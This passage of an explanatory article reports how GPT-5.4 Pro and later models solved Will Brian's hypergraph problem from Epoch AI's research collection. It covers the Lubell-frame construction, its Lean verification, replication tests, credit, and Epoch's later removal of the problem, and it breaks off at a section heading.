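connecting vertices that join exactly those blocks. Here C(t − 1, s − 1) is the number of ways to choose *s* − 1 things from *t* − 1, which is an entry in Pascal's triangle. For *t* = 4 the relevant row is 1, 3, 3, 1. With B = 3, each pair gets 3/3 = 1 vertex, each group of three gets 3/3 = 1, and the set of all four gets 3/1 = 3. These are the 13 vertices above.

The weights control how many connecting vertices can count at once. Suppose that the group T contains *i* blocks with one selected edge and *m* blocks with none. A connecting vertex counts if it joins exactly one of the *i* blocks to one or more of the *m* blocks and to nothing else. For each of the *i* blocks, the number of such vertices is B times

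C(m, 1)/C(t − 1, 1) + C(m, 2)/C(t − 1, 2) + … + C(m, m)/C(t − 1, m)

This sum equals *m*/(*t* − *m*). GPT-5.4 Pro uses an algebraic identity for this step, but the result also follows from shuffling *t* − 1 cards, *m* of them red and the rest black. The first term is the chance that the first card is red, the second is the chance that the first two are both red, and so on. The sum is therefore the average number of red cards before the first black one. Each of the *m* red cards comes before all *t* − 1 − *m* black cards with probability 1/(*t* − *m*), so this average is *m*/(*t* − *m*).

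So the connecting vertices contribute B × *i* × *m*/(*t* − *m*) in total. T contains *i* + *m* of the *t* blocks, so *i* is at most *t* − *m*, and this contribution is at most B × *m*. The selected edges contribute at most B × *i* from inside their blocks. The total is therefore at most B × (*i* + *m*), which is the budget of T, so the pattern is a valid frame. When T includes all the blocks, *i* equals *t* − *m* and the total equals the budget, as in the case of four blocks.

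It remains to count the connecting vertices. All the sets of size *s* together get B*t*/*s* of them. Since *n* = B*t*, the total over all sizes is *n*(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*). If h_t stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*, substitution gives

H(n) ≥ t · H(n/t) + (h_t − 1)n

whenever *n* can be divided into *t* equal budgets for which all the weights are whole numbers.

### The new bound

The recursion adds (h_t − 1)*n* vertices at the top level. At the next level there are *t* blocks, each with budget *n*/*t*, and their connecting vertices again add up to (h_t − 1)*n*. The same happens at every level until the blocks become too small to divide. Each level divides the budget by *t*, so there are about log₂ *n* / log₂ *t* levels. For any fixed *t*, this gives

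H(n) ≥ ((h_t − 1)/log₂ t) · n log₂ n − O_t(n)

The last term allows for rounding and for the smallest blocks. It is at most a constant times *n*, and the constant depends on *t*. For large *n*, the coefficient of *n* log₂ *n* matters most:

| Number of blocks *t* | Coefficient of *n* log₂ *n* | Eventual ratio to the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 1.052 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 1.083 |
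| 10 | 0.581 | 1.161 |
| 20 | 0.601 | 1.202 |
| 100 | 0.630 | 1.261 |
| Limit as *t* grows | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 |

With two blocks, the coefficient is the same as the old one. The limit follows because h_t is close to ln *t* + 0.577 when *t* is large. The constants 0.577 and −1 matter less as *t* grows, and ln *t* divided by log₂ *t* is always ln 2.

Since *n* log₂ *n* multiplied by ln 2 is *n* ln *n*, the construction shows that H(*n*)/(*n* ln *n*) eventually exceeds any number below 1. For example, 100 blocks are enough to exceed 0.9. Brian and Larson's upper bound, H(*n*) < *n* ln *n* + 0.578*n* + ½, shows that the ratio also eventually falls below any number above 1, so it tends to 1, as they conjectured.

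This settles the leading term of H(*n*) but not its exact values. The proof also gives little information about how quickly the ratio approaches 1, since exceeding 0.99 would take more than 10¹⁸ blocks. The weights are whole numbers only if *n* is a multiple of every number from 1 to *t*. The smallest such *n* is 2,520 for ten blocks and about 7 × 10⁴⁰ for 100 blocks. Rounding the weights allows smaller values of *n* but loses some vertices.

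### Why the two bounds meet

Brian also says the solution "in some sense mirrors the intricacy of our upper-bound construction". The resemblance is easiest to see if we pretend a hypergraph can contain fractions of a vertex.

Take four edges, each with a budget of 1. By the rule for Lubell frames, each edge has one private vertex, each pair of edges shares a third of a vertex, each group of three shares a third, and all four share one whole vertex. The total is

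4 + 2 + 4/3 + 1 = 8⅓

These are the terms of the upper bound for *n* = 4. For every *n*, a Lubell frame with *n* edges and a budget of 1 for each would have exactly *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) vertices, which equals the upper bound.

The agreement comes from Brian and Larson's proof of their bound, which averages over ways of deleting edges. The weights in their proof are the reciprocals of a row of Pascal's triangle. A hypergraph could reach the bound only if every selection in the average reached the limit of *n*, since a single shortfall would lower the total. The Lubell weights, also reciprocals from Pascal's triangle, have this property. The two sets of weights are optimal solutions to a pair of dual linear programs, so each proves that the other can't be improved.

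Real hypergraphs need whole vertices. Multiplying the four-edge pattern by 3 removes the fractions but gives only 25 vertices for *n* = 12, fewer than the tree's 32. The pattern does badly because 12 of its 25 vertices are private, and private vertices use the budget inefficiently. Substituting a five-vertex tree for each edge's three private vertices raises the total to 33. For large *n*, repeating this substitution at smaller and smaller scales recovers nearly everything lost by avoiding fractions.

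Brian says he wants to understand why the bounds match so well, since he considers the match quite good for a problem in Ramsey theory. The duality explains why the weights fit together. It is less obvious in advance that repeated substitution loses so little, and only calculating the limit shows this.

### What the verifier asked for

The asymptotic theorem alone would not have satisfied the prompt, because an improvement that holds for all sufficiently large *n* might begin far beyond *n* = 15. GPT-5.4 Pro dealt with small values of *n* first, using only the frames for two and four blocks.

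If *n* isn't a multiple of 12, the method adds a small frame for the remainder. Two frames on the same blocks can always be combined, and their budgets are added together. For *n* = 15, the blocks have budgets 3, 4, 4 and 4, and trees for these budgets have 5 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 29 vertices. The frame adds 13 connecting vertices, and the remainder allows two more, which join the three larger blocks. The total is 44 vertices, one more than the tree has.

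The first answer proves an improvement by a factor of at least 57/56, or about 1.8%, for every *n* from 15 onwards. A direct calculation covers *n* from 15 to 59. The improvement is smallest at *n* = 32, where the new hypergraph has 114 vertices and the tree has 112. From *n* = 60, each of the four blocks has a budget of at least 15, so it already beats the corresponding tree by the required factor. The number of connecting vertices also exceeds the tree's by at least that factor, so the whole hypergraph achieves the improvement.

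This answer met the terms of the full problem but did not set a record for every *n*. At *n* = 20, its recursion gives 62 vertices, two fewer than Page's layers. GPT-5.4 Pro then searched through ways of combining blocks to find better hypergraphs for *n* from 15 to 25. It described the results as the best it had found but did not claim they were optimal.

*FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* contains a stronger finite result:

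H(n) ≥ (26/25)k_n for every n ≥ 15

At *n* = 15 this requires at least 45 vertices, since 26/25 of 43 is 44.72. At *n* = 20 the formula guarantees 63 vertices, though the hypergraph itself has 65, one fewer than the single challenge requires. The upper bound allows more, so a hypergraph with 66 could still exist. The asymptotic theorem doesn't settle this either, because it implies nothing about any particular *n*.

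The verifier could test the finite result at particular sizes, but the asymptotic theorem, which is mathematically more important, required a proof. The verifier would have accepted a program whose hypergraphs kept beating the trees by 4% as well as one whose advantage rose towards 38.6%.

### What Lean has checked

The Lean version of that proof is about 6,300 lines long, far shorter than the one for the unit distance result, because the hypergraph argument needs little beyond counting.

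According to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, one file defines hypergraphs, partitions, H(*n*) and k_n. Another proves the substitution theorem, and a third proves the bound with the factor 26/25. A fourth covers the Lubell frames and their asymptotics, and shows that H(*n*)/k_n eventually exceeds any number below 2 ln 2. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow all 6,300 lines, but should still check that the definitions and final statements match the original problem.

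Math, Inc. did not formalise the upper bound. The project takes it from Brian and Larson's paper, which the *European Journal of Combinatorics* accepted in April 2021. Lean has therefore checked that H(*n*) grows at least as fast as *n* ln *n*, but the claim that the ratio tends to exactly 1 also depends on a proof that people checked. There is little reason to doubt the upper bound, since Cervenjak and colleagues' shorter proof also gives it.

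### Old ingredients and a new step

Most of the ingredients were familiar. The trees already relied on building large hypergraphs from smaller copies. The reciprocals of the numbers in Pascal's triangle appear in Brian and Larson's upper bound, and the identity GPT-5.4 Pro uses to add them up is standard.

The new step was to join more than two blocks at once, with connecting vertices for every possible set of blocks, and to find weights that make this work. Brian told Epoch AI that he had wondered whether such an approach might be possible, but that "it seemed hard to work out". He lacked the weights, and without them it is hard to tell whether the idea helps, because poorly chosen weights can easily exceed the budget or do worse than the tree.

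The order in which the model found the pieces also bears on how original they are. In the transcript published by Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the frame with 13 connecting vertices after being told not to search the internet. It gave the general weights only after its prompters sent it a link to Brian and Larson's paper and mentioned the conjecture. The proof of the upper bound may well have led it to the general formula. But the first frame already had the right weights for four blocks, so the model had the decisive idea before it received the link, though it may have remembered something useful from its training data.

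The solution also leaves open part of the problem that led Brian and Larson to H(*n*). They wanted to know how many pairs of incompatible ideals guarantee that a single set chooses between at least *n* of them. Their trees also gave a lower bound for this number, because a tree forks into two branches and a series can go to infinity in two directions. They could make the branches push each series on the stem in opposite directions, so that the effects might cancel.

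This doesn't carry over directly to the new hypergraphs. If a connecting vertex joins three blocks and we select an edge from each, at least two of the three edges must push the corresponding series in the same direction. Selecting just those two would still send the series to infinity, even though the vertex lies in both edges and so doesn't count towards a partition. The Lubell frames' budgets have no room for these extra successes, so a matching lower bound for the ideals would need another idea.

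## How the solution was obtained, confirmed and repeated

Epoch AI had access to GPT-5.4 Pro before its release and ran it on the whole collection in early March 2026. It solved none of the problems, including the hypergraph problem. Later that month, two people outside Epoch, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution to the hypergraph problem from the same model. Epoch announced it on 23 March.

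### Barreto and Price

Barreto was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Price, who was 23, had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they met on a Discord server about AI in the summer of 2025 and began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December. At first they used a free version of ChatGPT. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that an AI researcher later gave each of them a Pro subscription.

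Barreto was the stronger mathematician. By early December he had solved one Erdős problem in number theory without AI and partly solved another, according to Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper. Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He asks a fresh instance of the chatbot to check each one, and repeats this until he has something that looks right. Barreto then helps him find mathematicians willing to read it.

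Their first apparent success came on Christmas morning, when Barreto posted a proof for Erdős problem 333, believing it to be the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI system made by the startup Harmonic, to check the proof in Lean. Varsity reports that the arguments resembled earlier work.

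During these attempts, the two men noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts to make a problem seem easier than it was, which Barreto calls "gaslighting" the model. Epoch had encountered the same difficulty in its January tests.

### The conversation

The transcript that Epoch AI published begins with an instruction not to search the internet. The first message then describes the problem as a test of the model's ability to find "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions". It states Epoch's problem, slightly reworded, without suggesting how to build a better hypergraph, and ends with a reminder that the argument may need non-trivial, novel and creative elements.

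The message also doesn't mention that the problem is unsolved. The model is told to "show that" the improvement exists for some constant, as in a textbook exercise. Epoch's own prompt doesn't mention that the problem is open either, and it contains nearly the same phrase. The ban on searching may have mattered more than the wording, because a search could have led the model to Epoch's website, where the problem was listed as unsolved. This is a guess; testing it would require running the model many times with each prompt, and Epoch has reported no such comparison.

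GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem in its first reply, which contained the frame for four blocks, the proof of the 57/56 improvement and a working program. The proof was terse in places. For example, it cited "a direct check" as confirming the frame but did not include the check.

Barreto and Price's first message had been enough to get the answer that Epoch's verifier required. In their second, they asked how the new hypergraphs behave for large *n*, and the model calculated that their advantage over the trees would eventually reach about 8%. In the third, they linked to Brian and Larson's paper, pointed out that it conjectured a better constant, and asked how far the model could improve the constant. The model replied with the general weights and the limiting factor of 2 ln 2, which gave the theorem that settled the conjecture.

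The model later searched for better hypergraphs at small values of *n*. According to its output, it had checked those for *n* = 15, 17 and 21 exhaustively and was relying on its general argument for the others. The two men then asked for a self-contained report, detailed enough to withstand journal review, with a section on how to generate the hypergraphs in practice. The model produced a PDF with its source files and code. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* gives the report's title as *A constant-factor lower bound for H(n)*.

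The model produced every construction and proof in the transcript. Barreto and Price chose the problem, kept the model from looking it up, and asked for more once they had an answer. That last request made a large difference, because the first reply had already met the terms of the original problem. The paper they sent also gave the model a target, much as a supervisor might give a student a paper and ask whether the result can be improved. We can't tell from this one conversation whether the model would have found the sharp constant without the paper.

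Epoch published the successful conversation but did not report whether Barreto and Price had tried others, so we also can't tell how many came before it.

### Confirmation and credit

Will Brian, who had contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. He had wondered about a similar approach and told Epoch AI, "Now I see that it works out perfectly." His confirmation mattered because the verifier could not check the general claim. Math, Inc. credits the informal proof to GPT-5.4 Pro in its Lean version and calls Barreto and Price the "prompters".

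Epoch AI was similarly careful in its announcement, saying that the two men had "first elicited" the solution. "Elicited" is its usual word for getting a result from a model by prompting. It also congratulated Geby Jaff, who elicited a solution shortly afterwards. A second person's success would be useful evidence that the first did not depend on Barreto and Price's particular skill. But Epoch gave Jaff only one sentence, and did not describe the prompt or say how much Jaff knew about the earlier solution, so it is hard to say how independent this success was.

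Barreto later had professional ties to OpenAI, whose model he had used. By the time Varsity profiled him in early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic had all approached him. After another of the pair's results in April, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that he said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team. The result doesn't rest on his word, so these ties are not a reason for caution about it. The transcript and the proof are public, and models from two of OpenAI's competitors later solved the problem too.

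### Repeating the solution

Epoch finished its scaffold for testing models after Barreto and Price had found the solution. It then gave the problem to several other models, with four attempts each. Epoch AI reports these results, in which "xhigh" and "max" refer to settings that let a model reason at great length:

| Model | Company | Successes in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 2 |
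| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | Anthropic | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 0 |

Epoch added the last three models to find out which model was the first able to solve the problem. It wanted to include Gemini 3 Pro, but Google had already withdrawn it. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a related model, had failed in January, but it did not have the scaffold.

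The top three models solved the problem in 5 of their 12 attempts, and the bottom three in none of theirs. If all six had been equally capable, the top three would have had all five successes only about 2% of the time. So the two groups probably did differ in ability, and models from three companies seem to have become able to solve this problem at about the same time.

OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers. Google and Anthropic had no such access, but their models also solved the problem. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded because of something peculiar to OpenAI, such as training on this problem.

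The test gives much less information about any single model. Two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the results can't rank the three successful models. They are also weak evidence that a company's newer model is better than its older one. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were equally good, their one success in eight attempts would have been equally likely to come from either. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were equally good, the newer model would get both of their successes by luck about one time in five.

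The results also suggest that GPT-5.4 Pro's failure earlier in March may have been bad luck. The standard version of GPT-5.4 failed in half of its attempts, so one failure by the Pro version would be unsurprising if it was about as reliable. Barreto and Price may instead have succeeded because they had a better prompt than Epoch.

Another limitation is that a solution already existed when Epoch ran the test. The three successful models can't have learned it in training, because it was at most a few weeks old. If it was already online, they might have found it there, since the scaffold includes web search, at least in the version Epoch described in July. The three older models failed under the same conditions, which suggests the answer was not easy to look up, although a weaker model may also be worse at searching. Epoch published the successful models' solutions, so mathematicians can compare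 them with GPT-5.4 Pro's.

The most important gap is that Epoch did not check whether the other models could write a self-contained proof of the general result. Those models' accepted programs roughly match what GPT-5.4 Pro achieved in its first reply, and are not evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Opus 4.6 could have reached the sharp constant.

### The Clever Hans objection

A reader who commented on Epoch AI's announcement thought that people deserved the credit. The reader said that Barreto, Price and Brian had "miraculously managed to find the right prompt/response sequence", and compared the model to Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners, who tensed as he tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number. Hans usually got the answer wrong when the questioner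 did not know it.

The comparison does not hold literally, because Barreto and Price did not know the answer. Neither did Brian, who wrote the problem but takes no part in the published conversation. The closest thing to a cue is the phrase "show that", which implies that a better construction exists. Brian had thought this very likely, but a mathematician working on the problem could not be sure of it. That assurance may have kept the model going, but it contained no information about which vertices should join which blocks.

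A more plausible version of the objection is that people try many prompts, discard the failures and publish the conversation that worked. They would then have done some of the searching, though none of the mathematics. Transcripts alone can't refute this objection, because they show only the attempts that people chose to publish. The repeat test largely does, because Epoch fixed the number of attempts, reported the failures and let the models work without a person replying to them. The models produced a better hypergraph under these conditions, without anyone having to find a special sequence of prompts.

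The objection is stronger for the asymptotic theorem, because the only published evidence that a model could find it is a conversation in which two people asked for a better constant and supplied the relevant paper. But their messages contain no formulas, constructions or corrections of the model's mathematics. The model supplied the conceptual part, which Epoch had said mattered most to it, so Epoch labels the problem "Solved (AI)" on its page.

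The same pair's next major result took even less prompting. In April 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro Erdős problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, and got a solution from a single prompt. According to Scientific American, he did not know the problem's history. The model used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to prove the conjecture, said the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. People did a good deal of work on the result after the model had found the main idea.

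In general, Price's inability to check proofs is a more serious problem than the prompting. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background were posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or would read. The hypergraph problem was a better fit for an amateur because Epoch had a verifier ready and a contributor who knew the problem well and wanted to read the answer, so Barreto and Price did not have to persuade a stranger to spend a week on a proof that might be worthless.

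### The paper still to come

In March Epoch said that Brian planned to write up the solution for publication, possibly with further work based on the AI's ideas, and that Barreto and Price had the option of being coauthors. Epoch mentioned no such offer to Jaff. It also said that these plans matched Brian's predictions in the questionnaire. But Brian made both the predictions and the plans, so the match only weakly supports his rating until a journal accepts the paper.

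On 22 November 2026, eight months after the announcement, Epoch AI still described the hypergraph write-up as forthcoming and linked to no paper. The paper on problem 1196 appeared in May, about a month after Price's prompt, with Barreto, Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao among its authors. Epoch has given no reason for the hypergraph paper's delay. Brian may be working on follow-up questions, such as whether the new construction can be adapted to incompatible ideals, or he may have had other things to do.

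For now, the full argument is available only in the report that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote at the end of the conversation and in the paper that Math, Inc. published with its Lean files.

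## Whether it was the first, and why the problem was later removed

Epoch announced GPT-5.4 Pro's answer as the first AI solution in its collection, but an older model had already solved one of the original 14 problems. Epoch removed that problem on 5 March 2026, before announcing the hypergraph result, so it never counted the earlier solution.

### The problem Epoch removed in March

The mathematician Gergely Bérczi contributed the earlier problem, which concerns two algebras. An algebra here is a system for adding and multiplying polynomials under fixed rules. The first, called curvilinear, has one variable *t* and the rule *t*²² = 0. Every element is a combination of 1, *t*, *t*², up to *t*²¹, so the algebra has dimension 22. The second has three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*. Their eighth powers are zero, and so is the product of any two different variables. That leaves 1 and the first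 seven powers of each variable, so the dimension is again 22. Mathematicians call this algebra a spider because a diagram of it has three legs of length seven.

The task was to write down a family of algebras, depending on a number ε, that gives the spider at ε = 0 and the curvilinear algebra at every other value. A small example has two variables with the rules *x*² = ε*y*, *xy* = 0 and *y*² = 0. If ε isn't zero, then *y* = *x*²/ε, so *x* generates the whole algebra and *x*³ = 0. At ε = 0, the first rule becomes *x*² = 0, and *y* has to be a separate generator. The dimension is 3 in both cases.

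Bérczi and a colleague, Svendsen, had already proved that such a family exists for every monomial algebra, the general type that includes the spider, but their proof doesn't show how to write one down. Epoch AI's *Deformations of Curvilinear Algebras to Monomial Algebras*, the original problem statement, explains that explicit families would make certain calculations in geometry possible.

According to Epoch AI's *Explicit Deformations of Algebras*, GPT-5.2 Pro generated the solution in a scaffold built by David Turturean, who later also worked on the book problem. Turturean's *Explicit Deformation of a Spider Algebra to a Curvilinear Scheme* (2026) gives the full proof. It starts from three elements of the curvilinear algebra, *t*/(1 − *t*), *t*/(1 − 2*t*) and *t*/(1 − 3*t*). The product of any two of them is a multiple of their difference, so the proof can replace products with simpler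 terms. Turturean builds *x*, *y* and *z* from these elements and assigns them weights of 15, 16 and 17.

With these weights, each rule of the algebra has a single heaviest term, which is always one that must equal zero in the spider. The margin can be as small as 1. For example, *x*⁸ weighs 8 × 15 = 120, and the next heaviest term in its rule, *z*⁷, weighs 7 × 17 = 119. Multiplying each lighter term by a suitable power of ε removes those terms at ε = 0, which leaves exactly the spider's rules. Turturean proved that the dimension stays at 22 throughout and checked the long formulas in three computer algebra systems.

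It is unclear how much of this is human work. Turturean writes that AI tools played a substantive part in discovering and verifying the construction, and promises a detailed account in a companion paper. Epoch AI describes an AI-generated solution and "subsequent human elaboration", but does not specify which parts came from each.

Epoch removed the problem because it decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right. A general strategy for constructing such families would be publishable, and Bérczi had expected a solution to this one case to point towards such a strategy. On review, Epoch AI saw no reason to expect that. It admitted that it should have caught this before including the problem, and that it noticed only after GPT-5.2 Pro had solved it. (The note on the problem's page is dated 12 March, a week later than the changelog.)

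The solution is more general than this reasoning suggests. Turturean says the method extends to spiders with other numbers and lengths of legs. He believes his family is the first explicit one of its kind with three or more variables and a dimension above 8. He leaves open whether the method works for monomial algebras that aren't spiders, which a general strategy would have to cover. Epoch's decision is therefore defensible, though it would have been easier to justify if the case had been solved by an uninformative calculation. The page still marks the problem as solved by AI, but labels it "Novel example" instead of giving it a notability tier like other problems.

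### Earlier solutions elsewhere

AI systems had also solved open problems outside the collection before March. These included Erdős problem 728, solved by Barreto and Price, and problem 281, also in number theory, which Neel Somani solved with GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Terence Tao calling the solution to problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open mathematical problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao found its proof rather different from them. The same article describes Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of attempts at Erdős problems, which shows a success rate of only one to two percent.

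The earlier results also went beyond Erdős problems. OpenAI had published a case study in which GPT-5.2 Pro helped resolve an open question in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well one can learn from data.

So the hypergraph solution was a first only within Epoch's own collection, by Epoch's count. It differed from most of the earlier results because Will Brian had written down how much a solution would matter, and how many people had tried to find one, before anyone had succeeded.

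### What people made of it

Brian was the most enthusiastic. Epoch AI quotes him calling the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". He is best placed to judge how it bears on his own work, but he is also one of the few people who had wanted to know the answer for years.

In January, Epoch AI wrote that a solution to any problem in the pilot would be "a meaningful advance in the frontier of human knowledge". It was more restrained in March, when it announced that one Moderately Interesting problem had been solved and asked which would be next.

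Sceptics could reasonably point out that few people had worked on the problem. If only five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried to solve it, and an expert might need one to three months, it may have stayed open mainly because nobody had spent that long on it. Scientific American raises a related criticism of a more famous AI proof, which showed that a very large class of networks can be covered twice by at most eight loops. Prominent mathematicians had tried to prove that conjecture for years, but the proof needed few new ideas, and the article concludes that AI companies keep finding "easy" problems disguised as hard ones.

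Epoch published Brian's modest estimates for the hypergraph problem before it was solved, so it hardly hid how difficult the problem was expected to be. Brian reported a consensus that better bounds would need a conceptual breakthrough, and joining four blocks instead of two may not amount to one. But a short solution can be hard to find. Even so, Thomas Bloom says in his commentary for Epoch AI that he may lower his estimate of a problem's difficulty if its solution turns out simpler than expected, "if not officially, then at least in my view".

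Daniel Litt's test for record-breaking problems is whether the model did something new or only scaled up what already existed. The test also suits the hypergraph problem, which asked for a better lower bound. Computing power had little to do with the answer, and the weights that made the construction work were new to Brian. The result is modest but original, and a human author would get a paper in a specialist journal for work of this kind.

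### The caveats Epoch had prepared

In January, Epoch had named five circumstances that would make a solution less impressive, few of which apply here: human collaboration, prior art, conventional computing power, a misspecified verifier and sample bias.

Barreto and Price sent GPT-5.4 Pro the paper with the sharper conjecture only after it had solved the problem Epoch set, so human collaboration hardly counts against this solution.

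On its page about the problem, Epoch mentions no earlier result that had already solved most of it. The closest candidate, the research on unique coverage, was mainly about algorithms. If the model also drew on Brian and Larson's upper bound to find the general weights, that was ordinary use of earlier work, which Epoch had exempted.

One can rule out conventional computing power more firmly, because the hypergraphs come from a formula and neither general theorem depends on the model's searches at small sizes.

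A misspecified verifier would have mattered if GPT-5.4 Pro had submitted only a program, but it also gave a proof. The caveat is more relevant to the other models that solved the problem in Epoch's scaffold, because Epoch AI checked only their programs. It also fits the deformation problem well, where the verifier could confirm one family but the contributor was hoping for a strategy.

Sample bias does apply, as it does to every problem in the collection.

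None of the five covers what happened next, when the solution held up but Epoch no longer considered the problem good enough. Epoch had prepared for disappointing solutions to good problems.

### The removal in July

Epoch removed the hypergraph problem on 31 July 2026, the day it expanded the collection to 50 problems. It explained in its changelog that "in hindsight, the problem did not meet our minimum bar for notability", and added on the problem's page that this was true "regardless of the content of the AI solution". Epoch was therefore not saying that the solution was trivial, or that GPT-5.4 Pro had cheated or needed too much help.

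Epoch did not say where the problem fell short, but it may have been on the bottom tier's ten-year and two-team conditions. Brian and Larson's paper dates from 2019, so the problem was about seven years old and failed the age condition, unless one counts the older research on unique coverage as the same problem. The number of teams is more debatable, because Jacob Page was Brian's own student, Lauren Ostrea's program settled a single small case, and the people working on unique coverage had other aims.

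The contributor of the graph theory problem about books also rated it Moderately Interesting in the pilot, but it stayed in. It easily meets both conditions. Its upper bound dates from 1978, and Epoch AI cites recent work on it by Wesley and by a separate group, Lidický, McKinley, Pfender and Van Overberghe.

The descriptions of the higher tiers include nothing about a problem's age, so a seven-year-old problem could still have qualified as a Solid Result. The board presumably did not think that a strong specialist would regard this one as a typical piece of good work, and Brian had not claimed that one would.

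### Did Epoch move the bar?

A critic could say that Epoch tightened its criteria after AI had met them. In January the collection was for problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and the hypergraph problem met that description. The ten-year condition appeared only in the July version, four months after the solution. Epoch had already removed the deformation problem in March. According to the changelog, these are the only two problems that Epoch has removed for lack of significance, and AI had solved both before they were removed.

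The critic could also quote Epoch AI, which published its caveats in advance partly to avoid complaints about moving the goalposts. In a footnote, Epoch says it loves goalposts and "the whooshing noise they make as they go by", adapting Douglas Adams's joke about deadlines.

The other explanation is that the contributors' ratings in the pilot were provisional and Epoch later corrected one of them. In July the board applied the same written definitions to every submission, and one problem did not qualify. Keeping it only because AI had solved it would have been unfair in the opposite direction, since Epoch would have been counting a success on an easier problem than the new rules allowed.

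The pattern of removals is also less suspicious than it looks. Problems that few people have worked on are more likely to have a solution that everyone has missed, and they are also more likely to fail a test of notability. Even a perfectly fair review would therefore tend to remove solved problems more often than unsolved ones. And Epoch's financial interest, if it had any influence, should have worked against the removal, because the solution belonged to a model made by OpenAI, the only buyer of the verifiers. (Epoch does have an interest in its collection looking difficult.)

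Still, Epoch's assurance that the solution played no part in the removal is hard to test. The board reviewed the problem after the solution was public, and it is difficult to judge how much a question matters while ignoring that a chatbot has answered it. The board's ratings for all the early problems, with reasons, would help, but Epoch hasn't published them. If the board had also rejected an unsolved problem as not notable enough, that would be good evidence that it applied the same standard to every problem, but the changelog records no such case.

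The board members seem comfortable relying on hindsight. Litt says in his commentary for Epoch AI that what the collection reveals about AI's capabilities is "much more easily understood in retrospect", and Bloom expects to adjust his views as solutions arrive. They may well be right about the mathematics, but the pilot was meant to fix judgements beforehand. A preregistered study can add a second analysis with better criteria, as long as it still reports the first.

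Epoch has mostly done that. The hypergraph page is still online with the solution, the transcript and a dated explanation of the removal. It also still carries the label "Moderately interesting", the tier whose minimum the problem failed to meet. But readers now need an archived copy of the page to see Brian's other advance judgements.

The removal makes only a small difference to the totals. When Epoch launched the larger collection, AI had solved 3 of its 50 problems, or 6%. Restoring the hypergraph problem would have made that 4 of 51, or about 8%, and restoring the deformation problem as well would have made it 5 of 52, or just under 10%. The removal may have a larger effect on how people remember March 2026, because the collection no longer includes either of the first two problems that AI solved.

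The theorem is unaffected. Brian and Larson had sought it since 2019, and *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* contains a computer-checked proof of the half that was missing. The theorem also establishes how much the hypergraph method can prove about Brian's infinite series. Given a very large number N of series, the method guarantees that a single choice of positions sends about N/ln N of them to infinity. It can't be made to guarantee appreciably more, so a better result will need a different method.

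## The solutions that followed and who was credited

The week Epoch removed the hypergraph problem, it also recorded an AI solution to a more highly rated problem. More solutions followed in August, and by autumn ten of the 49 remaining problems had been solved, according to Yang-Hui He's count. The later solutions were mathematically more significant than the first, but it was often harder to say how much of the credit belonged to AI.

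### The 2-adic Galois group

Epoch AI's problem *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2*, rated a Solid Result, was to find a list of generators and relations that defines this group, called a presentation. For example, the rotations of an equilateral triangle have a presentation with one generator *r*, a third of a turn, and one relation, *r*³ = 1. Mathematicians already had presentations for some extensions of Q2, the 2-adic numbers, but not for Q2 itself.

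The prompt gave solvers a lot of help. It fixed the first two generators and a relation between them, described a simpler quotient of the group, named a theory that might be useful, and showed the format using the known presentation for the 3-adic numbers. A specialist would have known all this, but the prompt meant that a model did not have to look for it. David Roe, who contributed the problem, had suggested that it was difficult mainly because the answer would probably be messy.

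Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both produced answers in June that the verifier accepted, but an accepted answer could in principle still be wrong. Some exponents in the relations carry an infinite amount of information, and the solver gives only their remainders after division by 85,667,662,080, so the verifier can't detect errors beyond that precision.

In July, David Turturean obtained a full proof, working mainly with the newer GPT-5.6 Pro, and he and Roe wrote it up. On 28 July, the newsletter highlearningrate (2026) reported in *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* that Epoch now marked the problem as solved.

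Epoch AI credits Claude Fable 5 in its "Solved (AI)" label, although another company's model did most of the work on the proof. This is consistent with the prompt, which was for a presentation, not a proof. Mathematicians normally credit a theorem to whoever proved it.

### The last sporadic group

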